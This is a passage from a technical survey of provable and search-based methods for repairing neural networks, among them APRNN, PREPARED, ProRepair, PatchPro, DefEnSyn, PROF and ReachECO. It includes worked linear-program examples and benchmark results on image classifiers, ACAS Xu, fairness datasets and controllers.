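The disagreement is about what counts as a specification. Fu and Li's theorems assume a single convex set of allowed outputs that applies to whole linear regions. Under that assumption, no two requirements can conflict, and a patch always exists because it could replace the region's outputs with one allowed value. But the same paper defines point repair as giving each faulty input its own correct output, and claims completeness for that problem too. The theorems don't establish that claim, and Tao and colleagues' examples show that it is false. For images the flaw may seldom matter, because two images with different labels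 will rarely share one of the tiny linear regions of a 784-input network.

Tao and colleagues accept that REASSURE can always repair a single point, and say that PRDNN and their own tool are, like REASSURE, incomplete for several points. Unlike the other two, REASSURE can return a wrong answer without warning.

Fu's doctoral thesis, *Neural network editing* (2024), still describes the method as one that "provably corrects the behavior on the buggy input". Nobody disputes this for a single input, but the thesis abstract doesn't address the cases with several requirements. The abstract also describes *REGLO*, a later method that returned to changing weights. *REGLO* aims at global robustness, which requires every input in a region to withstand small changes. Any violation implies a large gradient somewhere, so *REGLO* looks for linear regions with large gradients and computes the smallest weight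 change that provably corrects them.

### Holding each unit to a linear piece

Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, solves a linear program whose constraints include the specification and inequalities that keep each ReLU on or off. It needs no patch or second channel.

In the one-input network, the outputs at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5 must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights from x into the three hidden units, b₁, b₂ and b₃ the units' biases, and b₄ the output bias. At −1.5, the original network has h₁ on and the other two off. APRNN keeps it that way:

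−1.5w₁ + b₁ ≥ 0, −1.5w₂ + b₂ < 0, −1.5w₃ + b₃ < 0

It adds the same three conditions for −0.5. With the ReLUs settled, both outputs are linear in the unknowns:

y(−1.5) = −0.75w₁ + 0.5b₁ + b₄

y(−0.5) = −0.25w₁ + 0.5b₁ + b₄

The two outputs must differ by at most 0.2, and they differ by −0.5w₁, so w₁ must rise from −1 to at least −0.4. At −0.4, with the old biases, the outputs are −0.2 and −0.4. Raising the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2 adds the 0.3 that both outputs still need, making them 0.1 and −0.1. Every unit stays on its original side of zero.

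APRNN changes the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Changing the biases as well keeps the problem linear, as it did in Papusha and colleagues' method.

Any solution of this linear program satisfies the specification, but the extra inequalities exclude some valid repairs, namely those that switch a unit on or off. APRNN therefore lets the user choose which units should be on, by naming a reference point whose activation pattern the repair should copy. For the three points at 2.5, 3 and 3.5, Tao and colleagues used 1.5, where h₂ is off, as the reference point for 2.5. The program then has a solution. For instance, changing the bias of h₂ from −2 to −3 and the output bias from −0.5 to −1 gives the required outputs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Choosing reference points takes trial and error, though, and a large network has too many patterns to try them all.

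### From the corners to everything in between

Imposing the specification only at the corners of a polytope isn't enough. In the earlier example, the output had to stay between 0 and 0.4 from x = 1.5 to x = 3. Repairing only the endpoints failed because h₂ turns on at x = 2 and bends the function there.

APRNN prevents units from switching inside a polytope by making every corner follow the same activation pattern. If a unit's input is affine over the polytope and negative at every corner, it is negative everywhere between them, so the unit stays off throughout. The same reasoning, applied layer by layer, shows that the whole network is affine there, so correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs throughout the polytope.

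In the example, h₂ must be off at both ends of the interval:

1.5w₂ + b₂ < 0, 3w₂ + b₂ < 0

Tao and colleagues solve the problem in two steps. The first step moves the bends so that none lies between x = 1.5 and x = 3. It changes the weight and bias of h₂ from 1 and −2 to 0.75 and −2.25, so h₂ turns on at x = 3 instead of x = 2, and lowers the weight into h₃ from 0.5 to 0.333. The second step corrects the outputs by changing the last layer. The weights on h₁ and h₃ go from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.6, and the output bias goes from −0.5 to −0.2. The output now rises in a straight line from 0.1 at x = 1.5 to 0.4 at x = 3, and the two negative points are still within bounds.

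In a deep network, the first step may have to be repeated for successive groups of layers. PRDNN has to list all the linear regions inside a polytope, while APRNN puts the whole polytope into a single linear region. APRNN's approach takes polynomial time in the number of corners, but a d-dimensional box has 2ᵈ corners. In a test on MNIST, APRNN got no further than 16 dimensions.

APRNN also depends on the activation function having linear pieces. Hardswish, which is used in image networks for phones, is curved between −3 and 3, so APRNN has to push every unit's input out of that range. Repairing 100 foggy digits lowered accuracy on clear digits by 1.3 percentage points with ReLUs, 25 with Hardswish, and 42 with GELU, the smooth function used in most transformers.

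### APRNN's results

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on 100 foggy digits. Each table cell gives the drawdown on clear digits, the generalization to 9,000 other foggy digits (both in percentage points) and the repair time.

| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3×100 | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |
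| MNIST 9×200 | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s | 0 / 0 / under 1 s |

APRNN did better than PRDNN on both accuracy measures for every network. The two tools started from different layers in the first and last rows, and the choice of layer can matter more than the method. In the middle row they used the same layer, and APRNN still generalized twice as well as PRDNN, with less than a third of the drawdown.

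On ImageNet, APRNN corrected 50 hard photographs in about 49 minutes for ResNet152 and 61 minutes for VGG19, while PRDNN ran out of memory. Accuracy on 50,000 standard photographs fell by 1.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Repairing the networks on 50 foggy photographs raised accuracy on the same photographs in thinner or thicker fog by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19. This doesn't show that the networks would do better on new foggy scenes.

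APRNN showed its clearest advantage over PRDNN on the rotated digits. It covered the five complete polytopes in 59 seconds, whereas PRDNN had needed over an hour for a sample of flat pieces. Accuracy on other rotated foggy digits rose by 61 points, and accuracy on clear digits didn't fall. But those foggy digits were all 8s, like the ones in the repair set, so part of the gain may come from the network becoming more likely to label any foggy digit an 8. The test on clear digits wouldn't reveal this.

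Tao and colleagues used APRNN to make the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ satisfy all five safety properties that apply to it. They divided the whole valid input space into 27,600 five-dimensional pieces. The repair took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies every property throughout that space. Neither Goldberger and colleagues' method nor PRDNN had achieved this for even one property of an ACAS Xu network. The paper doesn't report how much of the network's other advice changed in this repair. In a smaller repair covering 24 boxes, the repaired network violated a property on 0.6% of the inputs that the original network had handled safely.

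The low drawdown doesn't carry over to every task. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used APRNN to correct adversarial images on a version of VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10. They tried every eligible layer, and even with the best one, accuracy fell by 14 to 24 points after repairing 50 images and by 46 to 82 points after repairing 1,000. They were testing APRNN as a rival to their own method, and adversarial images are also a harder test than fog because each one is altered in a different way to fool the network.

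### Why not keep a list of corrections?

The lookup table described earlier is sound and complete for any point specification. In Tao and colleagues' tests, it raised the time to process 10,000 digits from 0.2 to only 0.26 seconds. So a proof that a repaired network gets a list of points right can't by itself justify changing the network's weights.

A repair has to be justified by how well it generalizes. A camera will almost never produce exactly the same image twice, so a lookup table of images would hardly ever be used after deployment. A weight change can help with new images, as APRNN's 31.5-point gain on foggy digits shows. REASSURE's patches cover a small region around each listed image, but they helped with none of the 9,000 other foggy digits, so REASSURE does little better than the table here.

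For generalization, however, provable repairs should be compared with fine-tuning, which with good settings generalized better than PRDNN in most of Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests on foggy digits. An engineer could fine-tune a network and then put any listed inputs that are still wrong into a lookup table. This would guarantee correct outputs for the whole list and might well generalize better than a provable repair. Methods that only repair points have no obvious advantage over this combination.

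The case for provable repair is stronger when the specification covers whole regions, since no table can list infinitely many inputs. Tao and colleagues tested a lookup, used in place of repair, that overrides the network whenever an input lies in one of the listed polytopes. It slowed the network considerably because each check required solving a linear program. But the polytopes in that speed test were five-dimensional boxes, and checking whether a point is in such a box takes only ten comparisons, so a lookup remains a serious alternative to repair for boxes. The case for APRNN's repair of the rotated digits is stronger, because checking membership in those polytopes takes a lot of computation and the repair also helped with images outside them.

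### One patch for each neighbourhood

Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, aims to protect a classifier from adversarial changes to particular images. The specification for each image is a box-shaped neighbourhood containing every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than a radius r. PatchPro trains a separate small patch network for each neighbourhood. At run time, the method works much like a lookup over these boxes, as an indicator outside the classifier checks which neighbourhood the input is in and adds the output of that neighbourhood's patch to the original scores.

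The training uses DeepPoly, a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs. For each wrong class, DeepPoly produces an affine upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the right one's anywhere in the neighbourhood. The loss is the sum of the positive bounds, so a loss of zero proves that no wrong class can win there. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the neighbourhood in two along the input that contributes most to the loss, which tightens the bounds, and then continues training.

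On three MNIST networks, PatchPro proved every neighbourhood correct for up to 1,000 images, with no drawdown. It also repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated a property, in about 21 seconds each, using one patch as large as the original network. The repairs changed none of the advice on 5,000 separate test inputs. REASSURE changed the advice on an average of 85% of the same inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its guarantee of locality.

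Most of this follows from the indicator, because a system that recognised the neighbourhood and returned the stored label would have the same efficacy and lack of drawdown without any training. Chi and colleagues also attacked the repaired networks again within the same neighbourhoods. PatchPro resisted every attack, while PRDNN and APRNN resisted almost none, but those two had been given only single adversarial images to repair, not the neighbourhoods around them.

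PatchPro's results on new images don't reflect realistic conditions. For an image outside all the neighbourhoods, PatchPro switches on the patches for the class the original network predicts and keeps them on for every altered version of that image. With this rule, 93.4% of test images withstood attack on VGG19 and 88.3% on ResNet18. These figures equal the networks' accuracy on clean images and stay the same however many images the repair covered. A system that stored its prediction for each clean image and repeated it for every altered copy would score the same. In practice, a classifier may receive only the altered image, and a wrong prediction would then switch on the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting altered images with a separate tool and acknowledge that misclassified inputs may get unsuitable patches, but they don't measure how well the whole system would work under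 those conditions.

The proofs also cover only the smaller networks. For VGG19, ResNet18 and two larger classifiers, PatchPro attaches its patches near the end of the network and estimates the range of features from sampled attacks. These samples may miss part of the real range, so the result has no guarantee.

### Short programs between two layers

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, insert a few lines of code where REASSURE and PatchPro add a network. Their tool, DefEnSyn, places the code just before the last layer, which receives between 256 and 512 features of the image. Each line replaces one feature with a constant, another feature, or a simple combination of two values. This program protected a CIFAR-10 classifier:

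v₃ = v₁₀₀ + 3.267

v₁₃₆ = v₂ / v₅₁

v₁₂₁ = −3.761

In trained classifiers, an attack tends to change a few features a lot and most only slightly, and many features are strongly correlated. A program can therefore replace a vulnerable feature with a sturdier one that carries similar information.

Choosing the features is the hard part. DefEnSyn tries a million random programs with one line, then a million with two, and so on up to ten. It scores each program by how many of 750 clean and 750 attacked images the classifier gets right. After each length, it updates the probabilities of each feature appearing on the left and right of the equals sign, favoring features from high-scoring programs. The whole search takes an hour or two, because only the last layer has to run for each candidate. DefEnSyn keeps 30 programs that change different sets of features, and the repaired network picks one at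 random for every input.

DefEnSyn raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier with 22 million parameters, from 7.7% to 77.4% under one common attack, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 79.7% to 79.5%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reached 52.0% under attack and 66.1% on clean images after about 49 hours. Against a different attack, which changes only a few pixels, DefEnSyn raised ResNet18's accuracy from 10.7% to 40.8%.

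All these attacks were "black-box", meaning the attacker could send images to the network and see its scores, but not how it computed them. Such attacks try small changes to an image and keep those that lower the score for the correct class. A network that picks a program at random may give two different scores to the same image, which disrupts the search. Some of the protection may therefore come from the randomness, and an attacker who knew the programs or averaged repeated answers might get past it.

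A test on backdoors supports this reading. A backdoor's trigger is fixed in advance, so there is no search to disrupt. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a single program raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 15.9% to 43.1%, but choosing randomly among 30 programs raised it only to 34.2%. Both beat the earlier repair method NNRepair, which reached at most 19.7%.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen say that DefEnSyn is neither sound nor complete. They chose to maximise the number of correct answers because a provable method fails outright if it can't satisfy every requirement, and failure becomes more likely with more than a few hundred inputs. In this respect DefEnSyn is closer to Arachne and the other search methods than to REASSURE, although it leaves all the original weights unchanged.

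## Repairing whole input regions by bounding the outputs, 2022 to 2026

APRNN has to list the corners of a region, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, measured the time and memory this takes. When 16 pixels of a digit image could vary, the box had 65,536 corners, and APRNN's linear program had more than a billion coefficients and took over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. APRNN must also give every corner the same activation pattern, which leaves few repairs to choose from, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points. If all 784 pixels can vary, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners, too many for any program to list.

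Newer methods repair a region without listing its corners. Some correct a few bad inputs at a time and then run a verifier on the whole region. Others calculate bounds on the outputs over the region and change the weights until the bounds are acceptable.

### Repairing one counterexample at a time

Goldberger and colleagues' loop alternates between correcting a list of inputs and verifying the whole region. It is an early example of counterexample-guided repair, where a counterexample is a violating input that the verifier finds. The approach is attractive because the repair method only has to correct a finite list of points.

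The loop may run forever, even on a trivial network. Suppose the output is y = b − x, the only parameter is b, which starts at 0, and y must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. This holds when b is at least 1. If the verifier always returns the midpoint of the violating inputs and the repair method makes the smallest change that corrects the output there, b goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, never reaching 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would end the loop after one round.

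Either of two conditions rules out such endless runs, provided that the verifier always reaches an answer and the repair method always finds a solution or proves that none exists. The first is that the weights can take only finitely many values, such as those that 8 bits can store. Each counterexample then eliminates at least the current setting, although the number of settings can be astronomical. The second is a safety margin combined with a limit on the size of the weights. In the example, requiring y to be at least 0.1 at each listed point moves b to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, and the loop ends. Bounded weights limit how steeply the output can change, so each correction also covers all inputs within some minimum distance of the corrected point, and finitely many corrections are enough to cover a bounded region.

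Fine-tuning doesn't satisfy these conditions, because it can stall even when a solution exists. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) write in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that repair by fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to terminate or make progress, citing a 2023 analysis by Boetius and colleagues.

### Bounds that are linear in the new weights

Interval bounds give the lowest and highest value each unit can take over a region of inputs. A verifier computes them layer by layer, starting from the input ranges. This is easy when the weights are known, but repair has to find them. In 2024, Tao and Thakur solved this problem with PREPARED, a method that makes the bounds variables in a linear program (*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*).

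Suppose an input x lies between x̲ and x̄, and a unit multiplies it by an unknown weight w. The product xw is largest at x̄ if w is positive and at x̲ if w is negative. PREPARED doesn't need to know which. It introduces a variable v̄ for the upper bound and requires:

v̄ ≥ x̲w and v̄ ≥ x̄w

Whatever the sign of w, v̄ is then at least as large as every possible value of xw. Both constraints are linear because x̲ and x̄ are known numbers. Similarly, the lower bound v̲ must be no larger than either x̲w or x̄w. A unit with m inputs adds up the bounds on its products and its bias:

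z̄ = v̄₁ + … + v̄ₘ + b

z̲ = v̲₁ + … + v̲ₘ + b

These constraints can express the unit's range exactly because the inputs in a box vary independently. A layer with m inputs and n units needs 4mn + 2n constraints, which comes to 313,800 for 784 pixels and 100 units.

Next comes the ReLU, y = ReLU(z). Its upper bound has to satisfy two linear constraints:

ȳ ≥ z̄ and ȳ ≥ 0

The exact lower bound would need the condition "y̲ ≤ z̲ or y̲ ≤ 0", and a linear program can't express "or". PREPARED instead sets y̲ = cz̲, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. This lower bound is always valid but may be loose.

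A single neuron shows the whole calculation. Let y = ReLU(wx + b), with w = 1 and b = 0, and let x range from −1 to 2. The output reaches 2, but the specification allows at most 1. The constraints are:

v̄ ≥ −w, v̄ ≥ 2w, z̄ = v̄ + b

ȳ ≥ z̄, ȳ ≥ 0, ȳ ≤ 1

Together they require b − w ≤ 1 and b + 2w ≤ 1. The smallest repair in the ℓ₁ norm lowers w from 1 to 0.5, after which the output never exceeds 1. Lowering b to −1 would also work, but that change is twice as large.

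In the next layer, the bounds on the inputs depend on the new weights, so they are unknowns too. If that layer's weights could also change, the constraints would multiply one unknown by another. PREPARED therefore freezes the weights of all later layers and changes only their biases, as APRNN does. With a frozen weight W, the upper bound on a product is ȳW if W is positive and y̲W if it is negative, and both are linear in the unknowns. The program passes the bounds through each layer to the outputs, where they must meet the specification.

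The layers before the repaired one don't change, so an ordinary bound calculator such as DeepPoly can compute fixed intervals for their outputs. The linear program then has to represent only the repaired layer and those after it, which lets PREPARED handle large networks.

### Repairs that the bounds miss

Every solution of the linear program is a valid repair, because the true outputs always lie within the bounds. But the bounds may be too wide to prove that a valid repair works. Suppose the same neuron must output at least 0.5 for every x from −1 to 2. Raising b to 1.5 achieves this, and with c = 1 the program finds a repair of that size. With c = 0.5, z̲ has to reach 1 instead of 0.5, so the smallest repair grows to 2. With c = 0, the lower bound is always zero and the program has no solution. PREPARED can therefore fail even when the layer can be repaired.

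The bounds on the outputs cause a further loss. To guarantee a class, PREPARED requires the lowest possible score for that class to exceed the highest possible score for every other class, even if no single input produces both extremes.

Tao and Thakur prove that the linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the network. This result doesn't cover specifications that allow a choice of outputs, such as "weak left or clear of conflict" in ACAS Xu. For those, PREPARED solves a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it can take exponential time in the worst case.

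### Problems from the verification competition

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. They left out two because their software didn't support sigmoid activations, and one because the bound calculation ran out of memory. In a single-property problem, the method has ten minutes to repair a network that violates one property. In an all-properties problem, it has an hour to fix every violated property without breaking those the network already satisfies.

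No efficient method existed for comparison, so Tao and Thakur built two counterexample-guided loops as baselines. One repairs the network with DL2, which turns logical constraints into a training loss, and the other repairs it with APRNN. Both use DL2 to search for counterexamples and run a full verifier, the competition's winner, only when that search finds none.

| Problems | Total | PREPARED | Loop with DL2 | Loop with APRNN |
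|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single property, all benchmarks | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Single property, ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Single property, reinforcement-learning controllers | 103 | 103 | 103 | 84 |
| Single property, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| All properties, all benchmarks | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |
| All properties, ACAS Xu | 42 | 42 | 38 | 40 |

PREPARED solved most single-property problems within 10 seconds and all of them within 45. The two loops did far better on ACAS Xu in the harder all-properties task, probably because they had an hour instead of ten minutes. Much of PREPARED's advantage on these small networks is therefore probably speed. Neither loop solved any single-property problems on the larger image classifiers.

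The competition supplies no test data, so Tao and Thakur couldn't measure how the repairs affected accuracy. A network can satisfy a single property by giving the same permitted output for every input. PREPARED discourages such repairs by minimising the weight change, but the 423 successes don't show that the networks were still useful.

Tao and Thakur do report accuracy for a test on image classifiers. They took 50 misclassified foggy images for each of two networks, with 17 million and 52 million parameters, and required the network to give the right label throughout a box around each image. Each pixel could change by up to half a brightness step (0.5/255) for CIFAR-10 and one step for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They also counted correct answers on 200 versions of the same images with thinner or thicker fog. One rival was a loop using SABR, a method for training provably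 robust networks.

| Network and method | Boxes proved (of 50) | Accuracy | Other fog levels (of 200) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0 | 79.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, PREPARED | 50 | 75.3% | 189 | 88 s |
| CIFAR-10, loop with DL2 | 50 | 73.6% | 197 | 4,780 s |
| CIFAR-10, loop with SABR | 50 | 57.1% | 200 | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, APRNN | 5 | 79.0% | 113 | 20 s |
| TinyImageNet, original | 0 | 28.9% | – | – |
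| TinyImageNet, PREPARED | 50 | 28.2% | 149 | 663 s |
| TinyImageNet, loop with DL2 | 47 | 22.8% | 190 | 4 hours (limit) |
| TinyImageNet, loop with SABR | 50 | 20.2% | 192 | 230 s |
| TinyImageNet, APRNN | 12 | 28.8% | 115 | 417 s |

Among the methods that proved all 50 boxes, PREPARED kept the most accuracy but generalized the least. The repairs that Tao and Thakur report for both networks changed only the last layer, so the technique for passing bounds through later layers contributed nothing to these results. They also repaired a BERT text classifier.

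Tao and Thakur also used PREPARED as the last step in training a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, where mass must be conserved and nothing may flow through the boundary. After ordinary training, the error in mass conservation was about 10⁻⁵. PREPARED repaired the last three layers for every blend of the training inputs and reduced this error to about 10⁻¹², the same as in the simulated data. The network's overall prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

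### Moving the features instead of the decision

PREPARED, APRNN and PRDNN often change layers close to the output. Ma and colleagues argue that this damages accuracy because those layers decide the class of every input. Their tool, ProRepair, keeps the later layers fixed and changes the earlier ones, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. It uses the preimage of the specification, which here is the set of feature values that the later layers turn into an allowed output.

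Computing the whole preimage is intractable, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it. To repair a single input:

1. Draw a box of fixed radius r around the input's current features.
2. Calculate linear lower bounds on how well the later layers meet each requirement over the box. If all the bounds are at least zero, the whole box lies in the preimage.
3. Otherwise, move the centre to the point in the box that most improves the requirements not yet proved, according to the bounds, and return to step 2.
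4. Train the earlier layers to move the input's features towards the centre of the final box.

The output must be correct once the features are within r of the centre of the box. ProRepair's loss measures the distance to the centre because a loss based on the distance to the edge would approach zero as the features neared the edge, and training could stop just outside the box.

To repair a region, ProRepair puts this procedure inside a counterexample-guided loop. It uses bounds on the whole network to guess the worst input in the region, and repairs that input if it violates the specification. It then tries to verify the region. If this fails, it cuts the region in half, which tightens the bounds, and repeats the process on the pieces. It chooses where to cut by multiplying the width of each input dimension's range by that dimension's estimated effect on the unproved requirements. The loop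 always ends because every failed round adds at least one piece, and ProRepair reports failure once there are more than 10,000. It can therefore miss repairs, but it never returns an unverified network.

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violated property φ₂, which forbids a network from rating "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average, and ended with about 150 pieces per network. When it chose cuts by width alone, it repaired 34 and needed more than twice as many pieces.

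APRNN repaired only 8 of the 36, after Ma and colleagues divided the input space into more than 500 pieces by hand. It failed on N₂,₉, which Tao and colleagues had repaired for all five applicable properties, including φ₂, using 27,600 pieces. A finer division might therefore have raised APRNN's count, although ProRepair has the advantage of finding a suitable division by itself. The comparison doesn't cover side effects, because the training and test data for ACAS Xu aren't public.

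ProRepair also handled many more dimensions than APRNN. On CIFAR-10, APRNN handled at most 9 varying inputs, while ProRepair repaired all 50 test regions with 40 varying inputs and 41 of 50 with 160, in about two seconds or less on average. Accuracy stayed near 76.3% throughout. On MNIST, ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 regions in which each of the 784 pixels could vary, but by only 0.001. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step, so each region contains no 8-bit image other than the original. Larger regions give looser bounds, and Ma and colleagues name the verifier as the main limit on their method.

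When repairing lists of points, ProRepair generalized much better than the methods based on linear programs. The next table shows averages over 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and rotation, on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units. Each repair covered 100 images.

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
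| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 100 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |

The difference was larger for backdoors. Ma and colleagues used each method to repair a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10, using 50 images with a trigger blended into them. Accuracy on other triggered images rose from 10% to 68% with ProRepair, but only to about 17% with APRNN and PRDNN. ProRepair also kept 90.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 77.1% for APRNN and 80.7% for PRDNN.

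For a finite list, though, proving a repair only requires running the network on each input and checking the answer. The improvement in the table comes from ProRepair's training, a guided form of fine-tuning, so it strengthens the case for fine-tuning a network and then checking it. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that repairs to early layers did the most damage, but PRDNN changed one early layer with a linear program that ignored all other inputs. ProRepair spreads small training steps over many layers, which may explain why its results seem to contradict that finding.

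### The same decision for similar people

Individual fairness is easier to write as a specification than fairness between groups. It requires the network to make the same decision about two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. The region for each person contains all versions of that person with other values of the attribute. The network meets the specification if its outputs in the region are all positive or all negative.

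PROF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, first calculates interval bounds on the last layer's input features for each person's region and trains the earlier layers to narrow these intervals. If the intervals shrank to single points, every version of a person would get the same decision. Training doesn't narrow them that far, so PROF then changes the last layer under constraints that guarantee one decision per region. A binary variable represents each person's decision, which makes this second step a mixed-integer program.

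The paper's small example shows how much the choice of bounds matters. The network has two inputs, with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

Interval bounds allow each hidden unit to reach 14, which gives a minimum output of −1.8. But h₁ is large only when x₂ is positive, and h₂ only when x₂ is negative, so they can't both reach 14 at once. Their sum never exceeds 16, which makes the true minimum output −0.6. A repair based on the intervals has to guard against outputs that can't occur.

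PROF therefore uses symbolic bounds, which bound each unit by a linear function of the inputs. The upper bound is 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2 for h₁ and 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2 for h₂. Adding the two cancels x₂, so the sum is at most 19.6 instead of 28. Making every output in the region non-negative then requires a total weight change of about 0.098, compared with 0.129 for interval bounds and 0.075 if the exact range were known. The symbolic bounds no longer form a box, so PROF uses linear-programming duality, as REASSURE does, to turn them into linear constraints on the new weights.

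The paper tests PROF on data about income, credit, bank customers and criminal reoffending. Each repair covered 100 people, and the table shows averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. GRFT trains the network to give similar outputs to pairs of similar people. The simple fine-tuning changes the protected attribute in the training data but keeps the label.

| Method | Unfair decisions, repair set | Unfair decisions, full dataset | Loss of accuracy (points) |
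|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 9.2% | 10.6% | – |
| PROF | 0% | 0.4% | 2.3 |
| GRFT | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3 |
| CARE | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.4 |
| Simple fine-tuning | 3.6% | 4.1% | 1.8 |

The proof covers only the 100 people and their regions, but PROF was also the fairest on the full datasets. The hardest single-attribute case was age in the reoffending data, where the original network treated 45% of people differently from an otherwise identical person of another age. PROF reduced this to 0.5% and lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.3%. A repair took 18 seconds on average. PROF also removed all unfair decisions from the repair sets when the specification covered two attributes at once, or let another attribute vary slightly, such as weekly working hours by one hour.

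On German credit data, PROF removed all measured unfairness, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate. The repaired network may therefore be fair only because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. On the income and reoffending data, accuracy stayed well above what giving everyone the same answer could achieve.

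On average, testing tools that search for unfair cases found 84% to 95% fewer after PROF's repairs. But for race in the income data, one tool still found 74% as many cases as before. Unfair cases can therefore be easy to find even when the rate of unfairness over a whole dataset is low.

### When the requirement concerns a sequence of decisions

A controller reads the state of a system and chooses an action, which leads to a new state. Safety depends on the whole sequence of states and actions, or trajectory. For example, a car may hit an obstacle despite braking as hard as possible in the last second, because it was going too fast several seconds earlier, and correcting the controller's output just before the crash wouldn't prevent it.

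Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO to find the earlier decision. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of box-shaped cells and choose one action for each cell. The controllers they tested are trained by gradient descent but are equivalent to digital circuits, so the division into cells is exact.

ReachECO starts with a box of initial states and calculates a larger box that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision. It repeats this at each step, splitting boxes at the borders between cells. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action. If no action helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Every state that might follow the chosen action must also have a safe action, so the "there exists, for all" pattern of region repair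 repeats at every time step.

The same cell may come up at several points in a trajectory, and two fixes may require different actions there. A constraint solver therefore chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the fixes, favoring actions close to the original ones. ReachECO also stores states from which no available action can avoid an accident, so it doesn't search from them again.

The finished repair is a lookup table that corrects the controller's action in some cells and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The system's trajectories can still change outside the corrected cells, because one new action can take the system to states it wouldn't otherwise have visited. ReachECO therefore repeats its safety analysis from the first step that a correction could affect.

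Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns as repaired is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. They also prove that the procedure ends, because the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite. If the search tries every action, ReachECO finds a repair whenever its reachability bounds are tight enough to prove some repair safe. The last two results assume that the constraint solver always finds a solution if there is one. Kresse and colleagues call trying every action "largely aspirational", and in practice ReachECO tries a selection of actions.

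In a cruise-control task, a car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved that they would never crash from initial states covering about 96% of those in which a crash was still avoidable. The repair took 2 seconds and changed 8% of the controller's behaviour when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is inevitable. Without that set, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13%, though considering only full braking as an alternative action made the repair easier.

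When given the exact set, a counterexample-guided loop that fine-tuned the same type of controller also produced a proof of safety. It took 25 seconds but changed 97% of the behaviour. Fine-tuning without that set or a verifier took 47 seconds and made none of the controllers completely safe, even in simulation. Kresse and colleagues also used REASSURE to patch a conventional ReLU controller. The patch changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but their verifier couldn't process the patched network, so they had no proof that it was safe.

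In another test, a controller for a car moving in two dimensions caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't rule one out after the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never visited several of those cells. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the calculated boxes may have included states the car could never reach. In the second case, ReachECO changed correct behaviour only to make the proof work.

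## Sixteen repair methods tested under one protocol

The developers of a repair method usually compare it with its rivals themselves, on networks they choose. A study by You and colleagues instead tested sixteen methods on the same five networks. The study was a response to doubts in industry, for which it cites the group's earlier interviews with 22 developers about testing systems that keep changing, published in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

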